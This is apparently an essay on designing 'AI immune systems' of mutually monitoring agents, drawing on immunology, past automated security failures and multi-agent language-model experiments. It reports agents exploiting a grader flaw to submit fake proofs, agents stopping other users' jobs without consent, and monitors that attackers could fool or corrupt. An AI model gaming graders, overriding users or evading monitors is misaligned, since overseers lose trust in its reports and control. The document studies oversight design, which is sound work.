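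In a Google DeepMind experiment, some AI agents objected to cheating but could not stop it. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 472* how the researchers set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical problems and forbade cheating. After the agents had solved 37 problems correctly, one found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes the exploit had spread and the agents had used it to pass off fake proofs for the other 34. Twenty-four agents refused to cheat and tried to defend the rules, for example by warning others or filing reports. But nobody was reading the reports as they came in, and the agents could not remove fake proofs or penalise the cheats.

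Honesty also put agents at a disadvantage in this experiment. A problem left the pool once any agent had submitted an accepted answer, so honest agents used computing time on proofs only for cheats to claim the credit first. Five agents hesitated, then began to cheat under this pressure. All 100 agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so sharing a "genome" did not make them all respond the same way. The experiment supports the idea that AIs can defend a norm without being told to, but the researchers had supplied this norm, and defending it did not make the agents follow it.

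The body's defence also depends on having more resources than its attackers. Fruit of Preterition's *The Immune System as Anti-Optimizer*, an informal essay by a writer who admits to knowing little immunology, argues that immune systems can contain fast-evolving microbes because each microbe is simple and the body devotes whole organs to defence. An AI attacker could be as capable as the monitors that face it. The AIS project accepts that monitors will need a lasting advantage in resources, but having every agent monitor every other takes a lot of resources. A thousand agents would need 999,000 monitoring links. If each monitored only ten others, the total would fall to 10,000, but an attacker would have to fool or corrupt far fewer monitors to shield any one agent from detection.

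### Who decides what counts as deviant

An immune system serves one body, and its "self" is roughly the set of molecules its T cells have learned to tolerate. That definition is physical and isn't directly tied to what is good for the patient. A transplanted kidney can save someone's life, but the immune system will attack it unless doctors suppress the response.

An ecosystem of AIs serves many people whose interests conflict. Suppose a company's invoice agent delays every payment until the last legal day. The company's monitor may classify this as good cash management, while a supplier's monitor may report it as abuse. Both can be accurate and still disagree because they serve different owners, so better detection would not settle the question.

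Shen and colleagues compare alignment, which sets the values, to a constitution, and their immune system to the police. The people who train the models and authorise their actions would decide what counts as deviant. This keeps people in charge, but the immune system would also enforce any mistakes in the values they chose. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear who would be responsible when an agent's defences block a harmless action.

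The AIS project would start with human standards and, in its semi-autonomous phase, begin moving towards standards that emerge from interactions among AIs and people. The argument for this shift is that AIs will try to get around rules imposed from outside but have a reason to keep rules on which their own survival depends. *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now* concedes that nothing guarantees people will find the resulting standards acceptable. To try to improve the odds, the project would feed human values into the AI society early and prepare people to adapt to that society's influence later.

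Rules that AIs adopt for their own survival could be durable and still be bad for people. For example, the AIs might come to see an agent as deviant if it helps people shut down other agents. The mature network would also watch for catastrophic acts that people commit through AI, so it could enforce standards against people who no longer controlled those standards.

*Guardian Angel* avoids some of this ambiguity by proposing a personal AI that imitates one user's personality, values and preferences, so it is fairly clear whom the AI serves. But when two people's guardians disagree about a payment, someone still has to choose the rule for settling the dispute. A guardian that imitates its user too faithfully may also help a dishonest user.

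Another option is to enforce only a few basic rules. Clark describes a plan from the think tank Forethought to send a copy of the same superintelligent AI, called a "nightwatchman", with every space probe. It would protect property rights, prevent astronomical suffering and the destruction of the universe, and otherwise leave colonists alone. A short list of rules is easier to agree on than a complete morality, but Clark notes that overly broad rules would be oppressive, while overly narrow ones might not prevent the nightwatchman's overthrow. Identical nightwatchmen could also all fail in the same way.

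### Testing without evolution

Natural selection has tested immune systems on living animals for hundreds of millions of years. Before modern treatment, boys with severe IPEX rarely lived long enough to have children, so selection kept removing the mutations that cause it. Many such deaths helped to set how many Tregs there are, how strongly they suppress immune responses and when they act. An AI designer who copies the immune system's general arrangement doesn't get these settings with it. Even scientists working on the immune system itself badly misjudged it in the TGN1412 trial.

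AI developers can test defences much faster than evolution can. They can replay old attacks, run thousands of simulated companies and discard defences that fail, without anyone dying. But the simulations include only the kinds of attack that a person or an AI has thought of. Banu lists irreversibility among the features of biology that do not carry over to AI, because developers can restart an agent. The company could restore its four hundred suspended agents in the morning, but this would not recover money that a thief had already moved out of reach.

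Tests also go out of date. Shen and colleagues warn that heavy use of vaccines may make attacks evolve faster, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Their vaccines would keep changing in response, so last month's tests would not cover the version in use today.

Supporters of AI immune systems reply that an imperfect defence is much better than none, since a person without an immune system would soon die of ordinary infections. But a defence without adequate restraint, like that of scurfy mice, can be worse than none while no serious attack comes. The biological comparison gives no way to estimate whether a particular set of monitors would be better or worse than none.

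### Design lessons that do not need biology

*Is suppressing AI anti patterns making them more dangerous*, an essay that uses immunology to support a theory about training AI, concedes that a claim resting on one biological analogy is fragile. Its remedy is to look for the same pattern in unrelated fields, where several ideas from the four designs also appear.

Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, gives a mathematical argument that, according to his employer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, supports a shift to continuous monitoring and updating after release. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, draws on ordinary security engineering to recommend several layers of defence, minimal permissions, verified identities for agents that communicate and the ability to undo harmful changes. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic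 Scientists notes that banks already use AI to flag unusual transactions within milliseconds. It also calls for defensive AIs to undergo the same attack testing and supply-chain checks as other critical systems, because a compromised defender would sit deep inside the infrastructure it protects.

When harmful acts are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. This gives a company good reason, even without the biological comparison, to limit how many agents one monitor can suspend, make suspensions easy to reverse, and let a separate system or person overrule them. The most useful idea from immunology here is that such restraints may need to be active all the time and vary from place to place, like the suppression of immune responses by regulatory T cells.

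AI researchers could also copy Sakaguchi's experiments, which compared animals with and without Tregs. A company could run the same monitors on the same simulated workload with and without an AI that restrains them, then count the frauds they catch and the innocent agents they suspend. If the restraining AI sharply reduced wrongful suspensions while the monitors still caught nearly as many frauds, it would be a working counterpart of a Treg, at least for the attacks in the simulation.

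## The record of automated defences in computer security

Computer scientists began building defences modelled on the immune system in the early 1990s, long before anyone proposed them for AI agents. These defences often worked on small, stable problems but became too slow or raised too many false alarms on larger ones. Other automated defences were not based on biology, and two of them, a worm released in 2003 and a security update released in 2024, badly disrupted the computers they were supposed to protect.

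### Negative selection

Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, turned the thymus's deletion of self-reactive T cells into a way of noticing changes to computer files. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls it the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer. The method, negative selection, has three steps:

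1. Cut the file into strings of equal length, such as 32 bits. These are the normal strings.
2. Generate random strings of the same length. Discard any that match a normal string, and keep the rest as detectors.
3. Keep comparing the detectors with the file. If one ever matches, the file has changed, because no detector matched the original.

Two strings match if they agree in at least *r* consecutive positions. If a match required all 32 bits, each detector would recognise only one of about four billion possible strings. A looser rule lets each detector recognise many. For strings of *l* bits, the chance that two random strings match is approximately

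*P* ≈ 2⁻ʳ × [(*l* − *r*)/2 + 1]

With *l* = 32 and *r* = 8, this is 13/256, or about 5%.

Forrest and colleagues wanted every computer to generate its own detectors, so that an attacker who got past one computer could not count on getting past the next.

### The cost of finding detectors

One detector misses a random change with probability 1 − *P*, so *D* detectors all miss it with probability (1 − *P*)ᴰ, which is close to *e*⁻ᴾᴰ when *P* is small. To keep the chance of a miss down to *M*, the computer needs

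*D* ≈ −ln *M* / *P*

detectors. For a 10% miss rate, that is 2.30/0.0508, or about 45. The number does not depend on how much data they protect.

Finding those 45 is the expensive part. A random candidate survives the second step only if it matches none of the *N* normal strings, which has probability (1 − *P*)ᴺ. The number of candidates that the computer must generate is therefore

*C* ≈ −ln *M* / [*P* × (1 − *P*)ᴺ]

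With 100 normal strings, about one candidate in 180 survives, so the computer has to generate about 8,300 candidates to find 45 detectors. The number of candidates needed doubles with about every 13 additional normal strings.

| Normal strings | Data protected | Detectors needed | Random candidates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 bytes | 45 | about 8,300 |
| 200 | 800 bytes | 45 | about 1.5 million |
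| 300 | 1,200 bytes | 45 | about 280 million |

A stricter matching rule reduces the number of candidates needed. Forrest and colleagues show that this number is smallest when *P* is about 1/*N*, at roughly 6.3 candidates per normal string, or 63,000 for 10,000 normal strings. But each detector would then match far fewer strings, so the computer would need about 23,000 detectors, and one full check of the data would take 230 million comparisons.

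Real programs were easier to protect than the formula predicts. Forrest and colleagues infected a small program of 655 strings with a virus called Timid, using *r* = 9. Ten detectors caught the infection in every trial. Finding them took about 7,300 candidates, whereas the formula predicts roughly 100 million. The gap is probably because programs contain many repeated patterns, while the formula assumes random data.

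The detectors did worse than predicted on random data. With 128 normal strings, 46 detectors missed 15.7% of changes, compared with a predicted 9.4%. This is probably because detectors that survive the second step are poor at recognising strings that resemble the normal ones.

### Undetectable gaps and false alarms

Some abnormal strings escape every possible detector. Suppose the normal strings are 0110 and 1111, and a detector matches a string when the two agree in three consecutive positions. A detector for the abnormal string 0111 would have to begin with 011 or end with 111. If it begins with 011 it also matches 0110, and if it ends with 111 it also matches 1111, so the second step discards it in either case.

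Researchers call such strings holes. An attacker can exploit them by assembling something harmful from normal fragments, and giving each computer different random detectors doesn't help, because no permitted detector can match a hole. Forrest and colleagues suggested cutting the data into strings of a different length on each computer, much as people's MHC molecules vary and display different peptides. Monitors of AI agents could have the same weakness. If a thief splits a fraud into payments that each look normal, monitors that examine one payment at a time will miss it, however many there are. A monitor that adds up a week's payments might catch it.

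Negative selection also scaled badly. *The DCA:SOMe Comparison* (2010) reports that it first succeeded at spotting unusual system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, but had problems with scaling and false alarms when researchers applied it to network connections. *Going back to our roots*, a 2005 review of computing inspired by biology, describes a theoretical analysis of strings like those above, in which every proposed way of generating detectors took time exponential in *r*. The stricter rule that saves random candidates therefore makes these algorithms slower. In a comparison on numerical data, a standard statistical method that learns the boundary of normal data matched or outperformed negative selection.

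Normal activity also changes. According to *Artificial Immune Systems* (2010), the basic algorithm learns what is normal only once and is suitable only for small problems where normal activity is limited and unlikely to change. Unfamiliar activity is not necessarily an intrusion, so a high rate of false alarms may be unavoidable (*Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection*, 2008), even with faster computers.

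### Danger theory

The immunologist Polly Matzinger argued in the 1990s that immune cells respond mainly to signs of damage rather than to foreignness. *The Danger Theory and Its Application to Artificial Immune Systems* (2008) applied this idea to computing as a possible way to overcome the limits of negative selection. A defence based on it would look for signs of damage, such as crashing programs or sudden heavy memory use, and then investigate whatever was active nearby.

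A monitor that follows danger theory could prevent some false alarms. When the imagined company switches to a new payment portal, the monitor would not flag the unfamiliar address unless money also went missing or suppliers complained. But it would not flag a thief's address until then either, which is acceptable only if the first loss is small or recoverable.

### IBM's automatic cures

Jeffrey Kephart's group at IBM worked on speeding up the response to viruses. In *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, Kephart warned that people were writing new viruses at an accelerating rate and that better-connected computers would spread them much faster. Human analysts could not keep up indefinitely.

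IBM's system ran a suspicious program on an isolated machine full of decoy programs and waited for it to infect them. The system then extracted a signature from the infected decoys, a sequence of bytes by which other computers could recognise the virus. It chose signatures that were unlikely to occur in legitimate software, a simple form of thymic selection. *Biologically Inspired Defenses Against Computer Viruses* (Kephart et al., 1995) reported that this immune system was still a prototype, although IBM was already selling a neural network that detected viruses. By 1997 IBM was integrating the immune system with a commercial product, and *An immune system for cyberspace* (Kephart, Sorkin and Swimmer, 1997) reported that the system could derive and distribute a cure within minutes of sensing an unknown virus.

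Kephart's approach is now more widely used than negative selection. Security companies routinely collect evidence of an attack from one customer's computers and send new defences to all the others. Negative selection is used mostly for specialised tasks. *Negative Selection Algorithm Research and Applications in the last decade* (2021) lists work on faulty motors, email filters and drone sensors. The method suits motors because a healthy motor behaves in much the same way every day.

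*Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1997) draws lessons from immunology, including diversity, imperfect detection and "no trusted components". Commercial security software, by contrast, largely relies on trusted components. One product often has deep access to every computer a company owns and automatically accepts instructions from its maker.

### Welchia

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In August 2003 the Blaster worm was spreading through a flaw in Windows for which Microsoft had released a patch the month before. On 18 August security companies discovered another worm, Welchia, that used the same flaw. Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* described how it deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. Bekker (2003), in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove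 Blaster*, called it an apparently misguided attempt to do good. Its unknown author had given it an end date, and according to a UC Davis notice it would reportedly delete itself on 1 January 2004.

Welchia did its worst damage while searching for computers to enter. Every copy sent out pings, short messages that check whether a machine is active, and these overloaded company networks. Some businesses lost access to critical servers, and the traffic kept administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. The security company Symantec raised its rating of the threat from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale.

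Welchia nearly halted web services on 50,000 PCs on the US Navy's internal network, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Blaster had never harmed this network, because the Navy's antivirus software recognised it. The trade site Smarter MSP adds that Welchia disrupted visa processing at the State Department and forced Air Canada to check in passengers by hand. Nicholas Weaver, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (2003) that the Navy's experience should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

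The Navy contained Welchia in about two days, once Symantec had released a signature for it. The patch would have kept the worm out, but the Navy was still testing it because earlier patches had caused problems. Captain Chris Christopher, who helped run the network, said that such caution usually helps but sometimes does harm.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on customers' computers. Part of the Windows sensor runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor nearly everything and block an attack before it begins. But when a program in the kernel fails, it can crash the whole computer.

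At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out new rules for detecting attacks that caused Windows computers to crash. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of these devices ran critical services, so the crashes disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. Channel Dive calls the outage the largest in IT history and puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

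CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definitions file, which stated that one type of rule used 21 pieces of information, and the sensor, which supplied only 20. The mismatch had done no harm for months because every earlier rule of that type accepted anything in the 21st position, but one of the new rules required a particular value there. When the sensor tried to read the missing item, it went past the end of its list into memory it could not use and crashed Windows.

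Several of CrowdStrike's own checks could have caught this, but their failures were correlated because none of them checked whether the 21st input existed. The program that validated new rules relied on the definitions file, so it too assumed that there were 21 inputs. The 12 automated test cases all accepted anything in the 21st position, as did the rule used for stress testing. Four rules of this type had already worked on customers' computers, which made CrowdStrike more confident even though they hadn't tested the faulty part. Running the new rule on a real sensor would have been more useful than all these checks together.

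Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but it did not repair those that had. Many restarted endlessly or stopped in recovery mode, and administrators often had to repair them by hand. The number of connected Windows sensors did not return to about 99% of its earlier level until 29 July.

### Which restraints were missing

Both disasters differed somewhat from autoimmunity because the damage came from how each defence spread and what it had the power to disrupt. Welchia correctly identified Blaster and removed it, and the CrowdStrike sensor crashed before it could classify anything, so more accurate detection would have prevented neither disaster.

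| Restraint | Welchia, 2003 | CrowdStrike, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | None. It entered computers without their owners' permission | Partial. Customers chose the product and when to install new sensor software, but not when to accept new rules |
| Rate limits | None that kept its pings from flooding networks | None on how many computers could receive new rules at once |
| Staged release | None | Only for sensor software |
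| A way back | It would delete itself, but only after more than four months | CrowdStrike could withdraw the rules, but crashed computers could not recover by themselves |
| Diversity | It spread among Windows machines with the same flaws | Computers with other security products kept working, but many critical services relied on Falcon |

Welchia's most basic fault was probably that it repaired computers without their owners' consent, because owners who had agreed to the repair could also have tested, scheduled or stopped it. A limit on how fast Welchia spread would have reduced the damage most directly, but it would also have slowed the work of removing Blaster, which was spreading without any such limit.

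The most important safeguard CrowdStrike omitted was staged release. The company already released its sensor software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that new detection rules bypassed both safeguards so that they could keep up with attackers. If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty rules to 1% of the affected computers and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

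Diversity did limit the damage worldwide, since more than 99% of Windows machines were unaffected, but it was little help to an airline that used Falcon everywhere. Suppose a security product has a 1% chance each year of crashing every computer it runs on. A company that puts one such product on half its computers and a different one on the rest has about a 2% chance of losing half of them in a given year. If the products fail independently, its chance of losing both halves in the same year is one in 10,000. Installing both products on every computer would be worse than using one, because either could crash all the company's computers. Adding regulatory AIs has the same drawback when each can stop every agent.

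### What changed by the end of 2026

CrowdStrike corrected the miscount and made the sensor check how many inputs it has before reading them. It also began releasing new rules in stages, starting with a small group of computers and pausing before each expansion to look for crashes or surges in false alarms. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that sensors can now detect repeated crashes and automatically switch a computer into safe mode. Customers can choose different schedules for test machines and critical systems, or lock their computers to one version of the rules.

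These restraints reduce protection somewhat. *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, warns that a sensor becomes less effective over time if its owner pauses updates. The Navy had also lost some protection by testing its patch carefully. With AI agents, even an hour's delay could be too long. If each infected agent in the imagined company passes a malicious instruction to one other agent a minute, half the thousand agents will be infected within about seven minutes, long before an hour-long test of a new defence on ten agents is finished. The company could instead immediately hold all outgoing payments, which is easy to reverse, while it tests a permanent rule on a few agents.

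Microsoft now requires makers of Windows security products to release every update gradually and watch for problems. It has also been building a platform that lets these products run outside the kernel, where a failure is less likely to crash the computer. Microsoft planned to give selected companies a private preview in July 2025, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), and the platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. However, Microsoft's *What's next* does not list Falcon support until the first quarter of 2027, and CrowdStrike says there that it will use the platform to "augment" its protection in the kernel. A faulty Falcon update could therefore still crash Windows, although it should now reach fewer computers before somebody stops it.

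CrowdStrike has a serious reason to stay in the kernel, since attackers work there too. Jeff Tang, a security consultant quoted in the Channel Dive article, said that a defender outside the kernel has only the same powers as the malicious software it is trying to stop. Each then has an equal chance of disabling the other. Designers of regulatory AI face the same choice, because agents can more easily switch off a monitor that has no more privileges than they do, but a monitor with many more can do much more damage when it fails.

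Moving out of the kernel could also make security products less independent of one another. Eight companies, including Microsoft, plan to use the new platform, which will take over some of the monitoring and blocking that each company had built for itself. Microsoft has added ways for Windows to recover if a security product causes problems during startup. But if the platform fails to report some kind of attack, every product that relies on it for that information could miss the attack at the same time.

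## Experiments with groups of language models

Regulatory AIs would mostly be language models, so researchers can test the idea by putting groups of these models together and seeing whether they restrain one another. Zenil's group had models debate ethics. Other researchers gave models tasks, such as building software or sharing a budget, and measured the results.

### Zenil's debates

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Zenil's team analysed 1,029 comments from debates it held on ten questions. Proprietary models debated in one group and open-weight models in another.

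In their preprint, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues planned to use GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama and Grok as the proprietary models, but their results cover ChatGPT, Grok-2, Gemini, Llama and Mistral, and do not mention Claude. They count Llama as proprietary, although Meta lets people download it. *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, lists 13 open models with 1.1 billion to 671 billion parameters, but several models in the results, such as the small models openchat and neural-chat, are not on that list.

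The questions invited extreme answers. One was how to stop the exploitation of natural resources and animals, "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". Others were about euthanasia, factory farming, free speech and universal basic income. The researchers told some agents to put people first, some to balance ecology against the economy, and some to maximise efficiency. A second experiment in the preprint had four roles: a conservation advocate, a technological optimist, a human advocate and an "unconstrained problem solver" whose only goal was efficiency.

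Each group also contained at least one provocateur. Among the proprietary models, a human expert in AI ethics tried to change the models' opinions by, for example, questioning the intrinsic value of human life. Among the open models, the provocateurs were two AIs. Mistral-OpenOrca attacked human-centred values, and TinyLlama proposed extreme measures such as having AI govern people to protect the environment. The agents took turns and could see the last ten comments. A debate ended after 50 comments or 45 minutes, or when the agents began to repeat themselves.

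### The Opinion Stability Index

To detect changes of opinion, the researchers gave each comment a score:

*OSI = 0.4 M + 0.3 C + 0.3 T*

*M* is how close the comment's meaning is to that of the previous seven comments in the debate. *C* is 1 minus the change in complexity since the agent's last comment, as a share of the full range of complexity scores. *T* is 1 minus the change in emotional tone, which a standard program rates from −1 to 1. A low OSI is supposed to mean that the agent has changed its mind.

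Suppose an agent opposes euthanasia throughout a debate, and *M* is 0.8. Its first comment is long and cheerful, and its second is short and gloomy, so *C* is 0.4 and *T* is 0.2. The index is then 0.32 + 0.12 + 0.06, or 0.50. If the threshold for that debate is 0.6, the index falls below it, and the researchers would record a change of opinion even though the agent's position stayed the same.

The open models shifted and varied more by these measures. Their comments formed more than 12 clusters when grouped by meaning, compared with at most five for the proprietary models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the change in meaning from one comment to the next was mostly below 0.4 for proprietary models but reached 1.0 for open ones. The human provocateur seldom changed a proprietary model's opinion and had the most influence on Llama. The AI provocateurs influenced most of the open models, especially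 openchat.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues have given contradictory accounts of what this means for control. In their preprint's abstract, they call closed systems "more steerable", but later in the preprint they conclude that open systems were more steerable on average. In the journal article, they keep the second version, attributing "greater steerability" to open models and "more limited controllability" to proprietary ones. The abstract's "closed" is probably a slip, because the same sentence suggests using these systems against proprietary AI. They also conclude in the preprint that proprietary models were more sensitive to human intervention, but the experiment could not establish this because no human provocateur took part in the open models' debates.

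### Problems with the debate experiment

The two groups differed in too many ways for a fair comparison. The open models faced two AI provocateurs while the proprietary models faced one person, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that the second provocateur probably contributed to the open models' greater variety. Running both groups with the same provocateurs, and again with none, would have separated the effect of the models from that of the provocation.

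The index is also a doubtful measure of opinion. *M* compares a comment with the recent debate, so an agent looks stable if it gives in and repeats what the others say, and unstable if it keeps its view while theirs change. The complexity score comes from splitting a comment's binary code into four-bit blocks. There are only 16 possible blocks, and nearly any paragraph contains them all, so the score mostly reflects the comment's length.

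The threshold is the median index for the topic minus half the spread of the middle 50% of scores. If the scores are symmetric, this is the 25th percentile, so about a quarter of comments fall below it no matter how steady the debaters are, unless the researchers' upper limit of 0.7 applies. The researchers checked a sample of the results themselves, without independent raters. ChatGPT, which took part in the debates, also sorted the comments by risk.

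Even with a perfect index, the debates would provide little evidence about safety. The journal article describes a simulated environment with resources and cooperative tasks, but its results concern only what the models wrote. No agent had the chance to do something harmful that the others could have stopped. The closest the models came to checking one another was when several open models disagreed with TinyLlama's extreme proposals. Mistral-OpenOrca met much less resistance. Only Qwen notably opposed it, and Qwen also often agreed with it.

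Zenil's group takes the open models' shifting opinions as a sign of resilience, but they could equally be a weakness, because an agent that changes its mind when others argue with it is easier both to correct and to corrupt. In the imagined company, a monitor that a fraudulent agent could persuade would be worse than a stubborn one. The models are also old by now, and newer ones may respond differently to provocation.

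### Software teams and safety leads

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do rather than what they say. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between the safety target and the cost target.

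The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders. Every agent in a run used the same Claude model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the coders could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

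Much of the gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it. Controlling for these three behaviours removed 84% of the average gap. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so this doesn't prove that they caused the gap.

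Having agents check one another did not reliably help. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed each other's work, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems. None of these closed the gap, and neither did making every coder personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better.

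The researchers also had teams build a program to recommend 50 out of 90 news articles. Half of the 90 were misinformation, including most of the popular ones, so agents had to trade accuracy against readership. The table gives the average improvement in safety over an ordinary team, in percentage points. Safety is the share of cases caught in the sepsis task and the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation in the news task.

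| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for the whole team | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead alone made no clear difference to the news program, possibly because ordinary teams noticed harm in only about 7% of runs on this task, compared with 27% on sepsis, and a lead can't fix a problem that nobody has noticed. Combining the lead with the document was the most reliable arrangement on both tasks, but news teams with both still did worse than a single agent.

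In a third task, teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals, including some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised the proposals' ethics scores above those of a single agent. With most of the other models, teams without an ethics lead scored only slightly below a single agent.

These results favour a specialised regulator over mutual monitoring, but they do not support using different models, because the safety lead was a copy of the agents it supervised. Its advantage came from having a clear job and the power to do it. The honest agents in Google DeepMind's cheating experiment could report fake proofs but lacked the power to remove them. A company could appoint safety leads without buying models from a second supplier, but a lead that is a copy of its team may miss the same problems the team misses.

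The sepsis score also doesn't count false alarms. A program that treated every patient would catch 100% of cases at an average cost of $4,000, and 31% of the sepsis runs did catch every case. Srinivasan and colleagues tracked costs separately and took the single agent's balance between cases caught and cost as their target. When a team with a lead and a document catches more cases than the single agent, it may also be treating more healthy patients.

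### One agent per user or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people and share a limited resource. It compared teams, in which each user had a separate agent, with a single coordinator agent that served everyone. The experiments covered 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

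In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value. The team achieved 30% when its agents could message one another and 7% when they could not. Agents in larger teams were also less likely to act. As the number of researchers rose from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

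Some agents restrained others without authority. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, whereas Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it, though the users whose jobs were stopped might not have considered this an improvement.

Whether a specialised agent helped depended on what caused the failure. For the computing budget, the researchers gave the Claude teams a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Teams of every size did better with a lead, even when the lead could only give advice. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams with four or eight users beat the coordinator.

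In another setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. The request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before the message had reached it. The researchers reran the failed cases with several remedies:

| Remedy | Requests honoured, Opus 5 | Requests honoured, Sonnet 5 |
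|---|---|---|
| None, only a second attempt | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Software blocks the order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Having a lead was no better than trying again, because the lead could also order too early. A simple software rule fixed much of the problem without judging anyone's behaviour, much as a list of approved accounts stops some bad payments.

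In a third setting, a fully booked clinic, new instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3% without a lead or a new software rule. Agents were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call. The coordinator reached 84.3% without these instructions.

Paliskara and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that many agents will organise themselves well. They are weaker evidence against using an ecosystem as a safeguard, because the coordinator was never malicious or compromised. If it had been, every user would have depended on a coordinator they couldn't trust. The experiment measured the drawbacks of dividing the work but not the protection that division might offer.

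Differences between agents can improve coordination. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), researchers gave groups of nine identical agents up to eight jobs to complete. With a model called Sol, groups completed 6.00 jobs on average with no extra information, 5.12 when all nine agents saw the same number, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. A Gemini model also did best with different numbers, but a Haiku model's choices did not change. The different numbers probably helped by keeping the agents from all making the same choice. This benefit did not require agents with different values, let alone misaligned ones.

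### Paying to punish free-riders

An ecosystem without an appointed regulator depends on agents that are willing to bear the cost of restraining others. Economists study this with public goods games. Each player receives *e* tokens and contributes *cᵢ* of them to a shared pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by *α* and divides it equally among *N* players, so player *i* ends up with

*πᵢ = e − cᵢ + (α/N) Σⱼ cⱼ*

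Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a language model play 15 rounds with *e* = 20 and *α* = 1.6. If all seven share one pool, a player who contributes a token gets back only 0.23 of it, although the group gains 0.6, so each player does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

Before each round, agents chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. In the first group, an agent could spend one token to reward another with one token or to punish it by taking away three. Agents therefore had a second reason to free-ride, since each would prefer that others pay for punishment. Including 20 tokens for the reward and punishment stage, each agent would receive 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

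The researchers compared the models with people in an earlier experiment by Gürerk and others:

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Punishments per reward | Average tokens per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 | not given |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 0.88 | 37.0 |

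The models trained to reason at length before answering, such as o1-mini, generally contributed less than the others. The four conventional models cooperated mostly without punishment, and all nine model versions punished less often, relative to rewarding, than people did. The o3-mini agents contributed nearly as much as the GPT-4o agents but ended up with less than if nobody had contributed, probably because each punishment destroys four tokens.

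These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but later work also found little benefit from punishment by peers. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), allowing costly punishment slightly reduced the models' contributions, whereas it sustains contributions among people. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and wrote their own rules in 30 runs. They proposed penalties for an overseer or the simulation itself to impose, but never proposed that individuals should pay to punish one another.

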